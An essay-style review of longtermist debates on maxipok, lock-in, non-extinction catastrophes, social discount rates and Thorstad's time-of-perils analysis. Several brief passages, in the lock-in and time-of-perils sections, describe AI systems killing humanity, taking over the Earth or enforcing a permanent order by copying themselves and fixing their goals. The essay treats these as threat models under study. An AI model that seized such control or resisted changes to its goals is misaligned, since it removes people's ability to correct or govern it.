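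MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures would be far more valuable given Dichotomy than without it, the possibility that Dichotomy is true could dominate her calculation. But to conclude that it does, she would need a way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Some of the available methods also have strange implications. They allow a theory on which valorium is 1,000 times better than other things to outweigh a more probable theory on which it is ten times better. A theory on which it is 100,000 times better can then outweigh both, and so on without end.

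Together, these points make a strict version of Dichotomy hard to believe, but it is less clear that they refute maxipok. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* says that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less useful than other rules, and that MacAskill and Assadi never directly argue that people would do better in expectation by following their alternative. The same commenter proposes a weaker Dichotomy, in which most of the permanent changes that would predictably take us away from the best futures would also destroy over 90% of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok would be a reasonable guide much of the time.

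There is also a political reason to keep the focus on survival. A third commenter says the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values the world should have permanently. A project to improve the future beyond ensuring survival could easily become a contest over whose version of that future wins.

### Whether anything else lasts

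Maxipok could be right even if futures vary continuously in value, as long as only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Because empires fall and moral fashions change, improving a constitution today might make no difference to life a million years from now, whereas the effects of extinction would last.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would justify a different rule from maxipok. If even a worldwide dictatorship will eventually end, the only thing to worry about is that no civilisation descended from ours will survive. But AI systems that killed every human could carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Someone who believed that all other effects fade would therefore have no reason to work on AI alignment, which many advocates of maxipok treat as the top priority.

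They also reject the claim that everything else washes out. They think it at least as likely as extinction that this century will bring lock-in, meaning that the world enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They describe two ways this could happen:

- Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike a human official, an AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload an old version to check that its goals have not changed.
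- Groups that settle space could keep what they first take. The distances between stars are so great that a group might be able to defend its own system against a much richer attacker, in which case the original division of territory, and the values that came with it, could last.

Events that look temporary could have permanent effects. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, develop general AI within those twenty, and never lose power again. This is one reason some longtermists now worry about concentrations of power as well as extinction.

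MacAskill and Assadi judge that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction, but they do not derive this estimate from data. One forum commenter doubts that even an AI system with fixed goals would behave the same way forever, because new evidence might change how it understood the concepts used to state those goals. Greaves and Tarsney, writing three years earlier, were also unsure about attempts to improve humanity's values and institutions permanently. Huge numbers of talented people have been pushing these in competing directions for thousands of years, and Greaves and Tarsney saw no clear mechanism that would make an improvement as permanent as extinction. Enforcement by AI would be such a mechanism if it worked. The value of these attempts therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems capable of such enforcement arrive soon and whether their goals stay fixed.

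If MacAskill and Assadi are right, longtermists should care about every decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Those decisions would include how to prevent extinction, but also what legal rights digital minds have, who owns resources in space and which institutions are in charge when general AI arrives.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The case for singling out extinction also assumes that humanity would recover from smaller disasters. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test this assumption with economists' standard models of population. They grant that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives in it, and ask whether preventing extinction is the cheapest way to add such lives.

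They start with governments that care only about people now alive and divide their safety budget sensibly. Such governments would move money between dangers until the last dollar spent on each saved the same expected number of current lives. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, so the last dollar spent on preventing the smaller disaster must lower its probability ten times as much as the last dollar spent on preventing extinction lowers the probability of extinction.

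Suppose a longtermist donor now adds one more dollar. If the smaller disaster would permanently reduce the population by a tenth, preventing it protects a tenth as many future lives as preventing extinction. But the dollar lowers its probability by ten times as much, so it does equal good on either project. If humanity would instead recover and lose only 1% of its future lives, a dollar spent on preventing the smaller disaster does a tenth as much good as a dollar spent on preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden therefore rank disasters by the percentage of future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. For extinction, this ratio is 1.

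For a disaster that kills people but leaves farms and factories intact, such as a pandemic, their three models give different answers:

- If social norms about family size determine how many children people have, survivors have as many as they would have had anyway. A disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population at half its expected size indefinitely, and the ratio is 1.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have more children until the numbers return to the old limit. The ratio is below 1.
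- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern birth rates, there is no fixed limit. Higher incomes help people afford children, but higher wages also make time away from work more expensive. With standard parameter values, the population partly recovers if the disaster kills less than about 13% of people, and falls even further if it kills more.

According to a summary of the later published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the ratio in the Barro-Becker model peaks at just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35% of humanity. At that ratio, killing about a third of humanity would eventually make the population more than 80% smaller than it would have been. That is hard to believe as a forecast for the next million years, and Alexandrie and Eden claim only that such ratios are possible.

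Their result for disasters that also destroy property is more robust. If a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of its capital, each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same. People then have no economic reason to change how many children they have, and the population stays at half its expected size. Preventing this war would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. In the Malthusian model, the same holds only if the war also permanently destroys half of the natural resources.

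They then apply this reasoning to bednets. They estimate that saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, using an existing figure, and add $40,000 to give the survivor an average person's share of the world's capital. If each life saved permanently enlarges the population in proportion, and 10^24 people will live in the future, then $100 adds about 275 billion future lives. That is around a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparedness, but less than a third of their figure for AI safety.

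Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this literally, because it assumes that the Barro-Becker model will hold indefinitely. Another reason for doubt is that a future with 10^24 people would probably be one in which humanity had spread as far as its resources allowed, and the Malthusian model fits that future best. Under that model, saving one more life today would add nothing to the final population. Alexandrie and Eden accept that Malthusian limits could return, for example if evolution favours people who want large families, or if AI makes growth so fast that land or energy runs short.

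Their framework also assumes that governments divide their safety budgets sensibly. If governments spend too little on extinction risk even relative to the number of living people it threatens, which is quite plausible for new technologies, then cheap ways to reduce it remain and extinction should rank higher than the ratio implies. A different difficulty, raised in the chapter's summary, is that nobody can buy protection against a disaster of just one size. A dollar spent on detecting outbreaks lowers the chance of mild epidemics, terrible pandemics and extinction. This makes it harder to show that preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective, or that something else is better.

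### How far the argument reaches

Greaves and Tarsney assume that the usual argument for longtermism is correct and ask how much it establishes. Their minimal version calls only for putting more resources into reducing the risks from technology. Their expansive version adds that many kinds of action would greatly improve the far future, that the far future should settle nearly every decision, and that both would remain true even after society had moved massive resources into improving it.

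Greaves and Tarsney conclude that most actions with a fairly robust case reduce the risks from technology, though sometimes indirectly. Diplomats who make war between great powers less likely also reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. More than half of the world's countries have health systems below the minimum international standard, and improving these would help contain a pandemic. Outside this category, they find two fairly promising options. One is to invest charitable money for a long time so that later generations have more to give, and the other is to promote the settlement of space. They are unconvinced by the case for faster economic growth on Earth, because living standards and population will probably level off eventually, and faster growth would only make that happen sooner.

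Greaves and Tarsney point out that some decisions offer no direct way to reduce existential risk. A transport minister can't lawfully send the railway budget to AI researchers, and nobody can secure a nuclear treaty through their choice of breakfast. An expansive longtermist might answer that breakfast still affects the far future. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth has some effect on humanity's prospects, for better or worse. If 10^30 lives are at stake, even this tiny effect could matter more than how the food tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive. It might work if the best spending on existential risk does ten billion times as much good as spending on bednets, but it probably fails if the advantage is only ten or a hundred times, because breakfast affects the far future so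 indirectly.

Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm figure for the share of resources that should go to reducing existential risk, but even a large shift need not mean that everyone lives on rice and beans and watches for asteroids. The returns to specialised work such as AI safety research might fall quickly, so that it needed only a small fraction of world output. After that, the best ways to reduce existential risk might be competent government, a healthy economy and a free, well-educated population that extremists find hard to recruit from. People who cared only about the present would want most of the same things. Greaves and Tarsney find this kind of society somewhat more plausible than the bleak one.

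## Discounting the future

Every calculation so far has counted a life a million years from now as much as a life today. But when governments decide whether to build a railway or a flood barrier, they reduce the value they give to future costs and benefits by a percentage for each year of delay, called the social discount rate. Over long periods, even a small rate removes almost all the value that the argument from the size of the future relies on.

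Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is 10^14 future people. If those lives are spread evenly over a million years and discounted at 1% a year, they count for as much as 10 billion lives today. On their other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would then count as saving 0.01 future lives instead of 100, which is less than the 0.025 lives that bednets save. AI safety would save more lives than bednets only at a discount rate below 0.4%. (This leaves out the people now alive whom a catastrophe would kill.) Even much larger populations count for little if they live late enough. At 1% a year, 10^24 people born ten thousand years from now count for far less than one person today.

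### The Ramsey rule

Economists often calculate the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published the theory behind it in 1928:

r = d + h × g

- r is the social discount rate.
- d is pure time preference, the yearly markdown on a benefit only because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- h is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If h is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If h is 2, it does a quarter as much.

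The h × g part involves no bias against the future. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about twice as rich in 35 years. With h at 1, £100 given to them will do only as much good as £50 does now, just as £100 today does less for a lawyer than for a cleaner who earns half as much. If we expected our descendants to be poorer, g would be negative and the same reasoning would give their money extra weight.

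The British Treasury long used a version of this formula. It set d at 0.5%, h at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for catastrophic risk, giving a discount rate of 3.5% (Freeman and Groom, 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*).

### Why growth does not make lives count for less

If people are twice as rich in 35 years, that won't make a fatal accident any less bad. The h × g part of the discount rate reflects how little an extra pound adds to the life of someone who is already rich, but a person who dies loses their whole life. The Treasury accepted this reasoning for health, so it left out the 2% for growth and discounted health benefits at 1.5%.

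Freeman and Groom recommend ending the separate health rate. Officials would instead convert health into money for each future year and discount the money as usual. The usual rate includes a 2% discount for growth, but richer people also pay more to stay healthy. If the money value of a year of health rises by 2% a year, that cancels the discount for growth, and Freeman and Groom expect no material difference to the results. If willingness to pay rises more slowly, the money method will discount future lives somewhat, and someone would have to justify that.

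So a discount on lives has to come mainly from d, or from the chance that those people won't exist. The next table shows how many future deaths one death today would outweigh at various discount rates.

| Yearly discount on lives | In 10 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 3% | 1.3 | 19 | 2.6 million |
| 5% | 1.6 | 132 | 39 billion |
| 7% | 2.0 | 868 | 490 trillion |

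At 5%, preventing one death now would be better than preventing the deaths of everyone on Earth in 500 years, several times over. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given at the University of Tasmania, adds that Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. The lecture's conclusion is that rates of 3% to 5% make sense for income but fit badly with the survival of future generations. Parfit had used a similar example, deaths from escaped radiation, in *The Further Future*, where he put one death next year above a billion deaths in 400 years. (At 5% that takes about 425 years, but nothing in his argument depends on the difference.)

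### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey himself set d at zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and thought it came from a weak imagination. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view.

The best-known modern statement of the case against discounting is *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), by the economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit. It asks the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a positive discount rate, the two thousand years between them could make her dessert outweigh the death. Nobody thinks a harm matters less because it happens farther away, and Cowen and Parfit see no more reason to discount it because it happens later.

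They accept that many things that matter tend to change with time. Later effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and we may have weaker duties to them. They object that a single yearly percentage obscures these reasons and misrepresents them. In the radiation case, someone may invent a treatment within 400 years, which makes the deaths less likely. That is a reason to lower our estimate of their probability, not to care less about the deaths that will still happen. The probability is also unlikely to fall by exactly the same percentage every year.

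Moral philosophers broadly agree that d, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. Mogensen acknowledges this consensus in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* before arguing against it. Economists are more divided. Freeman and Groom treat both 0 and 0.5% as plausible and keep 0.5%, but note that there is little good evidence about what the public prefers.

### The case for it

The simplest defence of discounting is that people are impatient, and public policy should respect what people want. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026), the health economist Matthew Taylor points out that children count down the days to their birthdays and adults put off going to the dentist. His colleague Hayden Holmes is less sure that this applies to health, which nobody can save or trade, and says many people would accept slightly worse health now to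 be healthier later. A person who puts off the dentist will also have the toothache herself, so her impatience is weak evidence that it is fine to leave harms to someone else.

A better version of this defence appeals to democracy. If voters care less about the year 2500 than about next year, officials who use a zero discount rate are replacing the public's values with their own. Cowen and Parfit reply that whether a government may overrule its voters is a separate question from whether the voters are right. Even if the government should defer to them, a voter deciding how much the future matters can't settle it by checking what the majority thinks. Future people, who have the most at stake, also have no vote. Some economists expect the problem to solve itself because people care about their children and grandchildren, who will care about theirs in turn. Cowen (2007) lists this view among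 the usual defences. Such concern may work for family wealth, but no family can rid the world of engineered pathogens for its heirs.

Mogensen thinks philosophers agreed on zero because they asked what is best from an impartial point of view, and so neglected the reasons people have because of their relationships to others. If parents may favour their children over strangers, perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near successors, and a positive d could express this.

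Partiality can't easily justify a constant discount rate, though. At 1% a year, each 25-year generation counts for 22% less than the one before, no matter how far in the future it is. People's actual concern for their descendants falls quickly at first and then levels off, as in Schwitzgebel's account of his own family. Partiality is also a better excuse for failing to help strangers than for harming them. A company that builds a dangerous AI system imposes a risk on later people, and it would be odd to defend this by saying that they are not close relatives.

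A zero rate also seems to require very large sacrifices. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that if an investment pays a return to every later generation forever and all of them count equally, any sacrifice short of our entire income would be too small, because a slightly larger one would always do more good. He thought people may reasonably give their own interests extra weight, and that a positive d allows for this.

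Discounting limits the sacrifice in Arrow's example only by accident. At any fixed rate, the same huge sacrifice would be required if enough people benefited. Discounting also implies that we should ignore distant people even when helping them would require almost no sacrifice. Cowen and Parfit instead propose a direct limit on how much any generation has to give up. This seems right to many who reject discounting, and Greaves and MacAskill leave room for such a limit.

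### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern. It concluded that strong action would cost about 1% of world output a year, while inaction would be equivalent to permanently losing at least 5% a year. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale who had spent decades modelling the same problem, favoured modest cuts in emissions at first and deeper ones later. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he traced most of the disagreement to the discount rate.

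| | Pure time preference (d) | h | Growth (g) | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus's values, with Stern's growth rate | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% |

At a discount rate of 1.4%, it is worth paying about $250,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century, compared with only about $18,000 at 4.1%. When Nordhaus put near-zero time preference into his own model, the recommended carbon tax rose about tenfold. But only about half of the gap between the two rates comes from d. The rest comes from h, which determines how much weight a pound gets in richer hands. Someone who agrees with Stern that all generations count equally could still use a rate of 2.7%.

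Nordhaus objected that Stern's values did not fit the returns people earn and the amounts they save. If other investments pay 4% or more, a government that spends on climate projects paying 1.4% leaves its descendants poorer than if it had invested the money elsewhere and passed on the proceeds. He also devised an example in which a "wrinkle" in the climate will reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards. With Stern's values, we should be willing to give up 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. If d were 1.5% and the other values stayed the same, the figure would be less than 0.5%.

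The economist Partha Dasgupta, who sympathised with Stern's d, showed that the problem came partly from h. In a simple model where investment earns 4%, Stern's values imply that society should save 97.5% of its output. With d unchanged, the figure falls to about 49% if h is 2, and to about a third if h is 3. A higher h gives less weight to later generations' gains because they will be rich, and more weight to our own losses because saving so much would make us poor. Dasgupta's result weakens the case for a positive d, since raising h can also avoid absurd demands when the benefit is extra wealth.

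Nordhaus's argument from investment returns is convincing for a sea wall, because the invested money can compensate the people whose land floods. It fails for extinction because no one would be left to compensate. High returns can still be a reason to save now and spend on safety later, but only if the danger is far enough away to allow the delay.

### The rates that governments use now

University of York (2026) reports that British ministers recently cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% and accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The rate change applies to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual that departments must follow for significant spending. The Treasury updated the manual in October 2026.

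The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal agencies, adopted a discount rate of 2% for regulations, falling to 1.1% for the most distant effects. It withdrew this guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 rates are 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The office's director also restored the 1992 guidelines for federal spending programmes, which use a standard rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). That rate is an estimate of the pre-tax return on private investment. It measures what the economy gives up when a programme draws money away from investment, not how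 much a later person's life matters.

Freeman and Groom recommend that the British discount rate decline over time, to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, because growth is uncertain. A more extreme example shows the effect. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit in 500 years is worth 1/145 of its face value at 1% and almost nothing at 5%, so on average it is worth about 1/290. A single rate of 1.1% would give the same answer, which is close to the lower rate because the 5% case adds so little to the average.

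They also recommend a starting rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that pay off mostly in a disaster, when people are poorer and each pound is worth more to them. Under their full schedule of rates, a benefit 125 years away keeps about 28% of its weight in such a project, compared with 4.5% in an ordinary one. They propose no standard rate beyond 125 years. Officials would instead have to work out the effects on welfare explicitly, as they would for projects large enough to transform the economy. A critic of longtermism therefore can't simply cite the Treasury's 3%, since the people who recommended it did not mean it for effects this large or this distant.

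### The chance that there will be no future

Almost everyone accepts giving later benefits less weight because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. Stern justified his d of 0.1% entirely on this basis, and it implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century. The older British allowance of 1% for catastrophic risk combined extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in proportions that the Treasury never specified. If it had all been extinction risk, the allowance would have implied only a 37% chance of humanity surviving a hundred years.

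This kind of discount is compatible with treating all generations equally, because each person who exists counts in full and the discount reflects only the chance that they won't exist. It also solves a technical problem for people who reject pure time preference. If the future might be endless, its total well-being can be infinite, which makes it impossible to say which of two policies adds more. The economist Peter Hammond and his co-authors show that, under certain assumptions, an uncertain date of extinction makes it coherent to maximise the expected total without any other discount.

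In their model, people partly control that date, and this makes a fixed rate unsuitable for existential risk policy. The Australian lecture writes the value of the future as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

u(c_t) is the well-being that people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the discount on that well-being. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, and E is the expected value. Most policies do not affect S_t. Suppose there is a 2% chance that everyone dies this decade. An official assessing a railway can multiply all the benefits after that by 0.98, because the railway does not change that risk. A programme that halves the risk raises the multiplier from 0.98 to 0.99 for every later year, and this is its whole benefit to later generations. If the official includes the 2% in a fixed discount rate, the calculation omits that benefit.

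A yearly risk that stays high after the programme ends would still make a long future unlikely, so keeping S_t separate doesn't make the future's expected value enormous.

### What discounting does not reach

At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for only about 33 times as much as one present year. But discounting has little effect on a catastrophe that is close. If a disaster is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, the average delay is five years, and a 3% rate reduces the weight of the deaths by 14%. Even the American rate of 7% reduces it by only 29%. Both reductions are far smaller than the uncertainty about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

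An official might also discount the years that each victim would have lived. At 3% a year, 40 more years of life count as about 23. But the same discount applies to the years of life that a bednet or a cancer drug adds, so it does little to change how those measures compare with preventing a catastrophe.

Someone who discounts at ordinary government rates therefore cannot appeal to the size of the future, but can still give reducing existential risk very high priority if the danger is near and likely enough. Cost-benefit studies that count only living people rely on this reasoning. Discounting also changes how the risks rank against each other. At 3%, a catastrophe 50 years away has less than a quarter of the weight of one today, and an asteroid due in 500 years has almost none.

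## What follows if the risk stays high

Many people who put existential risk first also think the risk is very high. In 2020 Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that a higher risk usually weakens the case for reducing it. If the risk is high and will stay high, humanity probably doesn't have long left whatever we do this century, so there is much less future to save.

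Thorstad discounts the future only for the chance that humanity won't be there. He grants that well-being adds up across everyone who will ever live and that we should maximise expected value. He disputes only how much value reducing the risk would add.

### A future with constant risk

Thorstad borrows a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, whom he credits in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Each century of human life is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of getting through this century, (1 − r)² of getting through the next one as well, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

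v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century the future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r.
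3. The project therefore adds (f × r) × (v/r), which is f × v.

Removing all of this century's risk raises the value of the future by v whatever the risk r is, because r cancels out. The value rises from 4v to 5v if r is 20%, and from 49v to 50v if r is 2%. In the more dangerous world, the project is ten times as likely to make the difference between survival and extinction, but the future it saves is a tenth as long.

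Someone might object that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so we should compare cuts of the same absolute size. That comparison weakens the pessimist's case further, because cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.05v if it starts at 20% and 0.5v if it starts at 2%.

These are still large amounts. If ten billion people live in each century, 0.05v is 500 million lives. Saving that many with bednets, at $4,000 per life, would cost $2 trillion, roughly 2% of the world's yearly output. On Bostrom's figures, the same one-point cut was worth about 4,000 years of output. Even with a constant 20% risk, it could make sense to spend far more on safety than the world does now, but each project would have to compete with other good causes on cost-effectiveness.

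### Better centuries and lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live longer and happier lives. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and the hundredth a hundred times as much. If v is the value of this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time instead, the same cut adds 4.5v at the higher risk and about 50,000v at the lower. Faster growth makes survival more valuable, but it also puts more of the value in distant centuries that a high-risk world is unlikely to reach.

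Steady percentage growth is an exception. At a 20% risk per century, growth of 25% a century (about 0.2% a year) is enough to make the expected value of the future infinite. Thorstad thinks no such growth can continue forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and well-being does not rise in proportion to income.

A project might also lower the risk in later centuries. Thorstad calculates that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century to come adds only five-ninths of v. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every century adds 45v. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper describes an AI system that permanently halves a 20% risk, which raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v. To get an astronomical gain this way, we would have to eliminate nearly all the risk for an extremely long time.

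### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" once it has the power to destroy itself, and that some civilisations learn to limit their use of that power and survive, while others perish. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. Surviving this century would then be worth 10,000v, which is v for the century itself plus 9,999v for the later ones. With an 80% chance of surviving, the future is worth 8,000v today, so removing this century's risk would add 2,000v. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, doing so would add only v.

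If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S,

where S is the value of the future after the danger has passed. The part before the plus sign is never more than v. The rest depends on humanity surviving all the other dangerous centuries too, so at a 20% risk it falls by a fifth with each century added. The table shows the value of lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Thorstad gives these figures for two or more dangerous centuries, and the first column of values follows from the same formula.

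| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life will follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

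If the danger lasts for only one century, the ordinary intuition is right, and doubling this century's risk doubles the value of removing a given fraction of it. The dispute therefore depends on how soon and how far the risk will fall.

### Whether the risk will fall

A later risk of 0.01% a century is optimistic. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about that level, so the risk from human activity would have to fall almost to zero. Pessimists think the present risk is high because new technology is dangerous, and future technology will be much more powerful.

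Sagan and Ord hope that our wisdom will catch up with our power. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad says this account lacks detail, and he doubts that such virtues would be enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population joined a world government, its leaders would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas the fall from 20% to 0.01% is two-thousandfold. But Thorstad considers only how much leaders would care. A world government could also end arms races, which no national government can do alone however much it cares. His doubt about patience is more convincing. Governments can appoint commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they are.

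**Space settlement.** Settling another planet would help protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. However, Ord's one-in-six risk estimate comes mostly from engineered pathogens and AI, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth but fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but humanity probably won't be able to build them for thousands of years. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving one thousand years.

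A very capable, well-aligned AI, meaning one with the right goals, might prevent other catastrophes, for instance by controlling civilisation and managing every risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but leaves it aside as too complicated for one paper. In the comments on Harris's summary, Larks objects that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thinks an AI able to fix everything forever is "severely unproven" and that Thorstad was right to focus on the arguments in the academic literature.

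Larks is right that the hypothesis still stands if nobody answers the strongest argument for it. That argument also sets AI risk apart, because successful alignment might reduce all the other risks. But a system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also enforce a permanent dictatorship, so aligning it with its owners' wishes would not be enough.

The danger may come mainly from new inventions, in which case it could pass once nearly every possible technology has been discovered. In the same discussion, Wei Dai argues that a civilisation at that point could build defences against all known threats and would have no new inventions to fear. The risk would then stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, which Dai considers maybe 20% likely. Thorstad's paper offers a partial answer, that defences can be dangerous too. A country that can deflect an asteroid away from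 the Earth might also be able to deflect one towards it. Dai's argument is still a good reason to expect the risk to fall eventually, but it doesn't show when. If the fall takes twenty centuries, almost all the extra value in the table disappears.

### Growth and the willingness to pay for safety

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for the time of perils is economic. Some economists believe that pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once people are rich enough to prefer clean air to more goods. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow a similar curve. We may be rich enough to build technologies that could destroy us, but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety.

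Thorstad objects that the risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also doubts the model's assumption that governments will spend the best amount on safety, because each would prefer to let others pay.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, respond with a new model in which the risk depends directly on the level of technology. They begin with state risk, the danger of living with a technology for as long as it exists. If people can engineer deadly pathogens, for example, every year brings some chance that somebody will. Stopping progress would not make us safe, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain eventually if it never falls. Faster progress shortens the time we spend at each dangerous level of technology, which lowers the total risk if the yearly risk eventually falls fast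 enough for survival to be possible. The yearly risk may still rise at first.

The model also includes a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, two conditions must hold:

- Spending all the extra output from growth on safety would be enough to lower the risk.
- Extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. In terms of the Ramsey rule, h must be greater than 1.

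With Stern's value of exactly 1, catastrophe is eventually certain in this model, even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. They assume a yearly risk of 0.1% today that rises for about 25 years before it falls, and calculate a 65% chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making. If all technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

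This doesn't show that faster AI development would be safer, because the jump has to advance every technology that affects the risk, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original paper, cites an argument for slower growth by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and that unsafe systems gain more from extra computing power.

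Speed also helps less if the danger comes from trying out each new technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. If each draw carries a fixed risk, drawing faster only brings the same risks forward. If experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, faster growth makes catastrophe more likely. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

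The new model resolves Thorstad's objection about consumption, but not his worry about governments. In the model, a richer world wants to be safer, and a single planner can act on that. Real countries have rivals, and wanting safety is not enough if each waits for the others to pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, and people who think the world spends far too little on safety already believe that policy is failing.

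### Corrections to published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to other people's calculations. The mistakes are confusing the risk over all time with the risk in one period, ignoring other risks, and assuming that the population will be as large as its environment allows. He published the paper in the journal *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

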